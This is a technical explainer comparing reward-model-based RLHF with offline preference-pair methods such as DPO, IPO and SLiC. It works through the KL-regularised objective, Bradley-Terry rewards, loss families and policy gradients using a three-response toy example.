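# Full Access to a Reward Model versus Offline Preference Data: What Changes in the Alignment Objective

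## What a reward model can tell you that preference pairs cannot

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. The model can already write fluent text and answer questions, and its developers want to shift it towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. The feedback they train it on usually takes one of two forms. A reward model is a second model that gives any response a numerical score. A set of preference pairs is a fixed collection in which each item holds two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Researchers disagree on whether the choice between them changes the final model.

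The classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses both preference pairs and a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps, following the version OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example questions and answers. They then collect human comparisons between responses and train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then showed that developers could skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. The success of this method, DPO, made the reward model seem optional.

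The policy, π, is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The preference labels reflect the judgments of a ground-truth judge, whose preferences developers want the policy to satisfy. For a commercial assistant, the judges are people. Experimenters often use a large reward model instead because human labels are expensive. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Nemotron-4-340B-RM, an NVIDIA reward model, both to pick the winners in the training pairs and to make the final evaluation of the trained policies. For some tasks, the judge can be a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether a response is correct, such as a unit test for code.

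### From winners to scores

Turning a pile of winners and losers into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce winners. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

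The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a large gap gives near certainty. To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels as likely as possible, which means minimising this loss over the dataset:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes fitting a reward model to preference pairs as logistic regression on reward differences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually build the reward model from the same architecture as the policy, and often from the same starting checkpoint, but replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number.

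The assumption is convenient and probably wrong in places. Swamy and colleagues call it unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters, although they adopt it for most of their analysis. A 50–50 split can mean that everyone finds two responses equally good or that two camps disagree strongly, and the Bradley-Terry model assigns both cases a reward gap of zero. Statisticians also developed the theory for contests among a known set of players. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical guarantees do not carry over directly to reward modeling, where one network has to supply the reward for every combination of prompt and response.

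### The objective and its solution

A policy that simply chased the highest score would be a poor product. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons: the reward model is only accurate near the kind of responses it learned from, and unchecked optimisation tends to collapse the policy onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy:

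maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that are rare under the reference. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

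This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, starts by writing the penalty inside the average and dividing everything by −β, which turns the problem into minimising the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

That is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the quantity in the denominator. The denominator, however, does not add up to 1 over all responses, so it is no probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function:

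Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The problem is now to minimise a genuine KL divergence minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and by Gibbs' inequality a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is the one that equals the normalised denominator, known as the target distribution:

target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

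The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the number of possible hundred-token responses has more than four hundred digits. Training methods therefore approach the target without computing Z(x). Reinforcement learning samples responses and scores them, while DPO uses differences in reward between responses, in which Z(x) cancels.

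### Three responses

In a toy example, one prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. The reference policy mostly produces A, but the judge gives C the highest reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. Training to the target raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.35, with a KL penalty of about 0.32, so the objective is about 1.03.

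A policy that always wrote C would earn the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference would be log 5, or about 1.61. Subtracting that from the reward leaves 0.39, which is worse than not training. The target depends on β. At β = 0.5 it is 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, close to always writing C. At β = 5 it is 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, not far from the reference.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same rewards determine the probability of each preference label. B beats A and C beats B with probability 0.73 each, since both reward gaps are 1. C beats A with probability 0.88, since that gap is 2.

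### What the pairs leave open

If every reward in the example were 10 points higher, the gaps and therefore the win probabilities would stay the same, so no number of preference pairs could reveal the change. Z would grow by a factor of e^10, to about 61,500, but every entry it divides would grow by the same factor, so the target would not change. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective.

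Pairs therefore fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that the zero level of a learned reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 3 on a medical question and 1 on a poem is no evidence that the medical answer is better. A verifier has a meaningful zero because a unit test can fail both responses in a pair, whereas a label that only names a winner cannot record that both are wrong. Knowing where zero lies helps in deciding whether to keep or discard an answer, but it does not change the target distribution.

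The size of the gaps between rewards does affect the target. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, their order is unchanged, but the target is now 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, barely different from the reference. A judge who always picks the higher-reward response would produce identical labels in both cases. Economists call such labels ordinal because they record only an order, and call feedback that also records magnitudes cardinal.

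Under the Bradley-Terry model, the amount of disagreement among labelers indicates the size of the reward gap. If 73 of 100 people prefer B to A, the estimated gap is the log odds, log(73/27), or about 1. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, and one label is not enough to estimate a frequency. In the toy case, with one independent label for each of the three pairs, the chance that all three labels agree with the true order is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.47. A reward model has to compensate by pooling evidence from similar responses to other prompts.

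Even an accurate preference frequency may not measure how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same importance. This matters when a policy cannot improve on every prompt at once, and some evidence suggests that it cannot. In a DPO run they tracked on 100 validation examples, 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. They also prove that no algorithm using ordinal data alone can always select the most preferred model from those available.

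Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a stronger version of this. They model post-training as learning to route prompts to a fixed set of abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. They show that for any algorithm that sees only preferences, there is some goal on which it falls short of the best reachable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of abilities. This holds even with unlimited noiseless data, and even if the preferences are collected online. They also argue that using noise to recover reward magnitudes requires knowing in advance how noise relates to strength of preference, and that the failure remains if win probabilities follow the rewards themselves instead of their exponentials.

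These worst-case theorems about a stylised model are useful because they separate the effect of the label's format from the effect of the amount of data, but they do not show how much an ordinary chat assistant loses. Zhao and colleagues add that a small number of cardinal queries (requests for scores), proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of abilities, is enough to hold the loss to a constant factor.

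People can supply such scores if the question is chosen carefully. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to move from one response to the other, and gathered over 25,000 of these judgments. The labellers reported that choosing a payment took roughly 6–10% longer than picking a winner. On held-out data, rewards fitted to the payments predicted payments with 56% less squared error than rewards fitted to winner labels. This test favours the payment data because it measures how well payments are predicted, but the winner labels evidently did not already contain the same information. A payment supplies the size of the gap between two responses, which the target distribution needs. It still leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined, but the target distribution does not need that constant.

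### Four kinds of access

Discussions of reward models often conflate two properties of the training data that have come up so far. The first is whether the responses come from a fixed source or from the current policy. The second is whether the label records a winner or a score.

Training is offline when the set of responses is fixed, iterative when developers regenerate it periodically, and online when the policy writes new responses at each step. People use these terms loosely, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that many methods described as online are only partly online because they collect data in batches between updates. Fixed responses may also differ from what the policy would write. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, combined responses from the model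 being trained with others from a wider pool. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, developers took the winning responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the losing ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

Preference labels differ in how much information they contain. A hard label shows which response is preferred, a soft label gives the probability that one response is preferred over the other, and scores give each response a number, so you can compute the gap between them.

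Moving from DPO to the classic RLHF recipe replaces preference pairs with a reward model's scores and offline responses with online ones, so a difference in results cannot be credited to either change alone. The two changes can be made separately, because people can compare new responses from the current policy and a reward model can score an existing dataset. Sun and colleagues designed their training loss to accept scores for responses of any origin, which let them switch between offline and online responses while keeping the same reward model and loss.

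Four kinds of access cover most of what developers have to work with:

| Kind of access | Which responses can receive a label | What the label records | What training learns about the judge beyond the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth judge or verifier, open to queries | Any, including ones just written | True score | Something new with each new response |
| Reward model learned from the same pairs, open to queries | Any, including ones just written | Estimated score | Nothing |
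| Fixed responses with scores | Those in the dataset | Score, and so the size of each gap | Nothing |
| Fixed pairs with hard labels | Those in the dataset | Winner | Nothing |

Coding tasks with unit tests belong in the top row, as do experiments in which a large reward model acts as the judge. If a company has only a set of human comparisons that it bought once, it belongs in the bottom row, but training a reward model on them puts it in the second. Whitfill and Slocum's payment data belongs in the third row, with the small difference that each number applies to a pair of responses.

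The "Nothing" in the second row is easy to miss because, in both of the top two rows, each response from the policy receives a numerical score. Swamy and colleagues explain the difference with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. Training a reward model on the pairs can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any, and neither can sampling new responses from the policy.

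In the toy case, suppose the labelled pairs compare only A with B, and the policy then writes C. A ground-truth judge would score C at 2, which is information the pairs don't contain. A learned reward model would also score C, but it would have to extrapolate from whatever C has in common with A and B, because none of its labels involve C. If it scored C at 0, the target probabilities of A, B and C would become 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, making the best response, C, the least likely.

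The extrapolation may still be good. The theorem limits how much information the scores can hold, but not how easily a training algorithm can use it, so a learned reward model could still help a policy get more out of the same pairs. The theorem also applies only when the reward model was trained on the same pairs the developer already has. A developer who downloads a reward model that someone else trained on a larger collection of comparisons gains evidence that their own pairs do not contain, although it comes from other labellers and other prompts. Whether a reward model adds information therefore depends on where its training data came from.

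## The view that both settings share one objective

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on the same pairs they could have given to DPO. On one view, RLHF with that reward model and DPO lead to the same policy, because both look for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective under whichever reward best explains the labels, and they differ only in the order of their steps. *From Approximation to Emergence*, the 2026 theory text, summarises RLHF and DPO as two views of one problem. The case for this view rests on algebra from 2023 and a theorem from 2025.

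### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran the same formula backwards. They start from the target distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking the logarithm of both sides, multiplying by β and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Anyone who has the optimal policy can therefore compute the reward from it, except for the last term. In the toy example with responses A, B and C and β = 1, the log ratios of target to reference are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, to each ratio gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

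Z(x) is still out of reach for a real model. But the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log(π\*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π\*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) )

For B against A this is σ(−0.03 + 1.03) = σ(1) = 0.73, as before. If a label compared answers to two different prompts, the partition functions would differ and would not cancel.

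The last step is to put the policy in training, π, where the unknown optimal policy stood, and to look for the π that makes the recorded labels as likely as possible:

DPO loss = −average of log σ( β log(π(winner|x) / π_ref(winner|x)) − β log(π(loser|x) / π_ref(loser|x)) )

The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with r(x, y) replaced by the implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability of y given x to the reference model's. A developer who runs DPO is therefore fitting a reward model, and doing so also trains the policy without a separate step.

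Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, scores built from probabilities are no less flexible than scores from a free-standing network, even though probabilities have to sum to 1. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function turns it into an implicit reward, and this shift is harmless because it is constant for each prompt.

### What each update does

For a single pair, DPO moves the policy's parameters in this direction, where r̂ is the implicit reward:

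β · σ( r̂(loser) − r̂(winner) ) · [ ∇ log π(winner|x) − ∇ log π(loser|x) ]

The bracketed term raises the log probability of the winner relative to the loser. The factor σ(…) is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the loser is preferred. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is 0 and the factor is 0.5. The factor drops to 0.12 when the winner's implicit reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

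DPO does not need query access to a reward model. Its loss contains four log probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model, and a developer can compute them by running both models over stored text. Reinforcement learning must generate and score new text because its objective averages over the policy's own responses. DPO replaces that average with one over the dataset.

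The source of the responses still matters somewhat, even in the original DPO method. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the pairs as the reference. When that model is unavailable, they fine-tune the reference on the winning responses to bring it closer to the data. In their 2023 tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO (proximal policy optimisation, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) at controlling sentiment, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

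### The equivalence theorem

The algebra shows only that the right policy fits the right preference probabilities. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two training procedures also agree on a finite, noisy set of labels.

Their simplest version drops the reference policy, sets β to 1 and rewards the policy for entropy, meaning for spreading its probability widely. Any policy then defines a reward function, namely the log probability it gives to a response, summed over tokens. DPO without a reference fits the Bradley-Terry model over reward functions of this kind. RLHF fits it over whatever functions the reward model can express and then runs reinforcement learning. If the two collections of functions are the same, the proof takes three steps:

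1. Both methods minimise the same classification loss over the same functions, so they find the same best-fitting rewards.
2. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus amounts to finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution exp(r)/Z.
3. When r is the log probability of some policy, that distribution is the policy itself. The nearest policy to it is the same one, so reinforcement learning returns what direct fitting had already found.

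Adding a reference policy multiplies the distribution in step 2 by that policy and renormalises it, and the rest of the argument holds with one extra condition. The paper summarises the result by saying that maximum likelihood is invariant to reparameterisation, meaning that describing the candidates in different terms does not change which of them fits best.

The version that Swamy and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026 states the result for sets of solutions, which matters when labels are sparse. Suppose the labels cover only A and B, and 73% favour B. Every policy that multiplies the reference odds of B over A by e minimises the DPO loss, whatever probability it gives to C. The labels also allow a reward model to give C any score, and each score leads to a different probability for C. The two methods have the same set of solutions, but the theorem gives no reason to expect two actual training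 runs to reach the same one.

Swamy and colleagues explicitly assume exact optimisation, matching function classes and, when there is a reference policy, realisability. The other rows below list conditions that are part of the set-up.

| Assumption | What it requires | Where practice departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | Both methods use the same pairs, reference policy and β | Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained on other comparisons |
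| Same preference model | Both methods fit Bradley-Terry | Some losses do not use it |
| Matching function classes | Reward model and policy can express the same rewards | The reward model outputs one number for a whole response, while the policy adds up one term per token |
| Exact optimisation | Reward fitting, reinforcement learning and DPO all reach their best solution | Developers stop early, and reinforcement learning works from samples |
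| Realisability | The policy class contains the best-fitting policies out of all possible ones | A real network may be unable to represent them |
| Finite optimum | Some finite reward fits the labels best | With one hard label per pair there may be none |

The two methods can agree even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two optima coincide more generally than Rafailov and colleagues had claimed. If the model is wrong, both methods reach the same distorted answer.

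Swamy and colleagues also appeal to the data processing inequality, since a learned reward model's scores contain no information that was not already in the preference pairs or the base model, and DPO has both. Generating text also reveals nothing about an outside world. A robot finds out what happens next by trying an action, but a language model that appends a token just gets the same text with one more token. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy by dynamic programming without sampling, as in the toy table, which took three multiplications and a division by Z. On this account, sampling is used because the full sum is infeasible to compute.

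They also doubt the textbook reason for online training, that a learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them, because a language model normally cannot delete what it has written. The March 2025 version gives an example based on SPIN, a method that treats a human-written response as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. They prove that with a linear loss, the model's responses contribute nothing to the expected update, which leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This result needs no assumption about function classes.

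This view is hard to fault if training is perfect, but it is a poor guide to imperfect training. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this, reporting that online DPO beat offline DPO in their own experiments.

### Other losses for the same pairs

DPO's logistic loss is one choice among many. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat reward learning as binary classification, where the task is to predict which response won. Statisticians have long had a stock of losses for such problems, and any of them yields a way to train a policy on pairs. The quantity they all work on is the margin, the amount by which training has shifted the log odds between winner and loser:

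m = log(π(winner|x) / π_ref(winner|x)) − log(π(loser|x) / π_ref(loser|x))

The loss is then f(βm) for some convex function f that slopes downwards at zero, so that training starts by widening the margin. A logistic f gives DPO, a squared f gives IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, and a hinge f, which is zero beyond a threshold, gives a version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The original *SLiC-HF* (2023) differs a little, because its margin leaves out the reference policy and a separate cross-entropy term keeps the model near its fine-tuned starting point.

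Working out the best margin for B over A under each loss, with β = 1, shows how differently they read the same labels:

| Loss | f(βm) | 51 of 100 labels favour B | 73 of 100 favour B | All favour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−βm)) | 0.04 | 1.0 | No finite optimum |
| Squared (IPO) | (βm − 1)² | 0.02 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − βm) | 1 | 1 | Any margin of 1 or more |

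Tang and colleagues prove that, for every loss in the family, the policy that minimises it is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for a reward model trained with the same loss. So the one-objective view does not depend on anything special about DPO. But the shared objective does not specify the reward, and the table shows that the choice of loss determines it. The logistic loss recovers the Bradley-Terry reward when the labels follow that model. With the hinge loss, the margin depends only on which response the majority prefers, so it is the same for a 51% preference as for a 73% preference.

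With the squared loss, the reward is the probability that a response beats a competitor drawn from the reference policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO as the usual RLHF objective with this reward. In the toy example, A, B and C have rewards of 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. With a penalty weight of 1, the target probabilities are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, much closer to the reference than the Bradley-Terry target of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Lowering the weight sharpens the target, but no weight makes the two targets equal, because these rewards, unlike the Bradley-Terry rewards, are not evenly spaced.

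IPO's reward for a response also depends on which responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the distribution the compared responses came from. Two developers with identical judges could therefore end up with different targets if they collected different responses.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) extends the family from pairs to rankings of several responses. Its optimal policy is again the reference policy multiplied by an exponential.

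### When every label agrees

Most datasets hold a single label per pair, so the last column of the table shows the usual case. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based their objection to DPO on this case.

With one label that ranks B above A and β = 1, the DPO loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Under the reference policy, B is 0.6 times as likely as A, and a margin of m multiplies those odds by e^m. B is therefore 89 times as likely as A at a margin of 5 and about 13,000 times as likely at 10. Under the true target, which reflects a 73% preference for B, B is only 1.6 times as likely as A.

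A larger β does not fix this. It changes how fast the loss flattens out, but the optimum stays at infinity. In the shared objective, a unanimous label implies an infinite reward gap, and the KL penalty for giving up A altogether is finite, so the penalty cannot offset the gap. Collecting a few more labels may not help much either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that is truly preferred 80% of the time. Three independent labels would all favour that response about half the time.

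Their remedy is to maximise the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, in place of a reward that can grow without limit. For hard labels this leads to a loss with a fixed target:

IPO loss = average of ( m − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ serves the same purpose as β (Tang and colleagues' β equals 2τ). For the pair A and B, τ = 0.5 gives a margin of 1 and makes B 1.6 times as likely as A. With τ = 0.1, the margin is 5 and B is 89 times as likely as A. The developer's choice of τ now controls how far the policy moves, which was the purpose of the KL penalty.

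However, the margin is the same for every pair, even one where 99% of people prefer the same response, so the agreement with the true target at τ = 0.5 is a coincidence. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also notes that IPO's target is the reference policy's log odds plus a constant, so the constant must be large enough to overcome any initial bias towards the loser. At τ = 1 the constant is slightly too small here, so B remains slightly less likely than A even though training reaches its target exactly.

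In theory, RLHF should have the same flaw as DPO, because a reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would also need infinite gaps between rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it doesn't fit them perfectly. Developers regularise reward models, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection. This is a problem for the one-objective view, because the two methods agree at an optimum where neither would be usable and differ where developers actually stop training. A defender can reply that developers can also stop DPO early or change its loss, and that neither fix requires querying a reward model.

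*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives evidence that the swap matters. It bounds the distance between the trained policy and an ideal one, and the bound worsens when the data cover the ideal policy's responses poorly or when the loss has little curvature. A loss with little curvature barely rises as the margin moves away from its best value, so it gives training only a weak signal for correcting errors. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss becomes exponentially flatter as the margin grows.

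They then trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to write short summaries, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Under the logistic loss (DPO), quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. Under the squared loss (IPO), it rose at a similar rate and stayed high. By the end, the average margin was about 73 for DPO, which shifts the odds by a factor of more than 10^31, and 4.7 for IPO. The measured curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. Leaving the reference policy out of the squared loss made the summaries slightly but consistently worse.

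Tang and colleagues had found less difference between losses in 2024. In their experiments, the variants gave similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference when β was tuned for each one, and the best β varied a lot. Agarwal and colleagues tried only three values of β. The two results are consistent if the main advantage of the squared loss is that it is less sensitive to long training and rough tuning, but both come from small studies on old models.

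### Better than the loser, but good enough?

A hard label omits the size of the gap between two responses, and changing f cannot restore it. Developers can supply that information from another source. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, gives each pair its own β, based on what the preference is about and how reliable it seems. Sometimes the size of the gap has been estimated, but the data format leaves it out. Haldar and colleagues scored five responses per prompt with a reward model and used the scores to filter out near-ties, but trained only on the order of the responses.

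A hard label also doesn't show whether either response is good. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine winners that would score 8 out of 10 and losers that would score 6. A model whose answers average 9 may get worse if training makes the winners more likely. They found this worry realistic because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

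DPO gives the developer little control here because its loss depends only on the margin. The margin widens if the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, but also if both become more likely and the winner gains more, or if both become less likely and the loser drops further. Agarwal and colleagues saw the last pattern in their summarisation runs with the logistic loss, where the probabilities of winners and losers both fell sharply.

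D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed two losses that specify whether the probability of the winning answer should rise or fall. The first raises the winner and lowers the loser, and suits data that are better than the model's own output. The second lowers the winner while still widening the gap, and suits data that are worse. They also built cleaner pairs by having GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to the model's own answers, so that winner and loser differed in few irrelevant ways. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their losses did best on every dataset they tried. The best combination raised the score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65% and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. But choosing between the two losses requires a judgment about quality that the pairs do not contain.

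The target distribution depends only on gaps between rewards, not on their absolute level. The preference data is missing one of these gaps, the one between the labelled winner and the response that the model would have written on its own. IPO cannot recover this gap any better than DPO can. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that both losses keep the ratio of the two labelled responses' probabilities near its reference value, but neither keeps the individual probabilities near theirs.

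In the toy example, suppose the reference is a good model that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its average reward is 1.70. The labels compare only A and B, leaving out the model's most common response, and training reaches the correct margin of 1. If C keeps its probability of 0.8, the average reward rises to 1.75. If C falls to 0.5 and A and B share the rest, it drops to 1.37. Both cases have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss. Adding a label that compares B with C would make the losses differ between the two cases.

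## The view that a model must be scored on its own responses

With query access, a developer can get the missing label between B and C, because the policy in that example produces C 80% of the time. If it generates two responses to the prompt, there is a 32% chance that exactly one is C, and only a 2% chance that the pair is A and B. Labels on fresh responses therefore concentrate on what the model produces most often.

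On this view, the KL-regularised objective itself requires such labels because it is an average over the policy's own responses, which change with each update. Estimating that average directly requires scores for responses generated after the dataset was collected. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two gaps between a fixed dataset and the policy. The dataset may come from a different model than the one training starts from, and the policy then moves further away as it learns. Fine-tuning on the dataset first narrows the initial gap but not the later one.

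DPO avoids the average over the policy's responses, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theorem gives how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls. In the toy example above, for instance, the same loss was compatible with an average reward of 1.75 or 1.37. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, adds that reinforcement learning can lead a model to good responses beyond its fine-tuning data.

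Importance sampling can, in theory, estimate a policy π's average score from stored responses without scoring new ones. If the stored responses came from a known model μ, multiplying each score by π(y|x)/μ(y|x) gives the right average for π, as long as μ could have produced every response that π can. But the weights become unusable for long responses. If π makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than μ did, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and a handful of responses dominate the estimate. Reweighting also can't supply scores for responses missing from the dataset.

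The argument is strongest when a ground-truth judge or verifier supplies the scores. Guo and colleagues note that a learned reward model has the same distribution gap as DPO, because its training pairs came from an older policy.

### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning improves the objective by estimating its gradient from samples. For one prompt, write the objective as a sum over responses:

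J = sum over y of π(y|x) · R(y), where R(y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

R(y) is the reward with the KL penalty folded in. The policy appears twice, as a weight and inside the penalty, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = sum of ∇π(y|x) · R(y) + sum of π(y|x) · ∇R(y)

The second sum vanishes. The only part of R(y) that depends on the parameters is −β log π(y|x), and π · ∇log π is the same as ∇π. The second sum is therefore −β times the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. In the first sum, replacing ∇π with π · ∇log π turns it back into an average over the policy's responses:

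∇J = average over y sampled from π of R(y) · ∇log π(y|x)

This estimator, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It needs a sample from the policy, the sample's score, and the sample's probability under both the policy and the reference model, but it does not need Z(x).

For the same reason that the second sum vanished, one can subtract any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response:

∇J = average of (R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x)

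Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual samples more informative. In the three-response example, training starts at the reference policy, where responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Without a baseline, sampling A produces no update because its reward is 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.7 from each reward gives the responses' advantages, which are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. Because A's advantage is negative, sampling it now makes it less likely.

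If the policy has one adjustable log weight per response, the expected gradient for each weight is the response's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. A's weight changes most because the policy samples A most often. A step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28 and raises the mean reward to 0.90.

Training stops at the target distribution, where the log ratios of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 offset the differences in reward. R is then 1.03 for all three responses, so every advantage is zero.

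### Reverse and forward KL

That common value of 1.03 is β log Z(x), the highest score the objective can reach. As the derivation of the target distribution implied, any other policy falls short in proportion to its KL divergence from the target:

J = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ target)

The reference policy scores 0.70 and has a divergence of 0.33 from the target, and the two add up to 1.03. Maximising the objective therefore means minimising the policy's divergence from the target. This divergence is called the reverse KL because it averages over the policy's own responses. The forward KL, KL(target ‖ π), averages over responses drawn from the target.

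Fitting a model to fixed data by maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on responses written by the target policy would therefore minimise KL(target ‖ π), where π is the policy being trained. DPO's data are labels, so it minimises the forward KL from the judge's label probabilities to those implied by π, averaged over the stored pairs. Neither calculation requires responses from π, so a dataset is enough.

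Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target, but they can rank other policies differently. A policy that always writes C has a reverse KL of 0.64 from the target, slightly better than the 0.71 of a policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The forward KL reverses this ranking. It is 0.75 for the second policy but infinite for the first, as it is for any policy that never writes a response the target sometimes writes.

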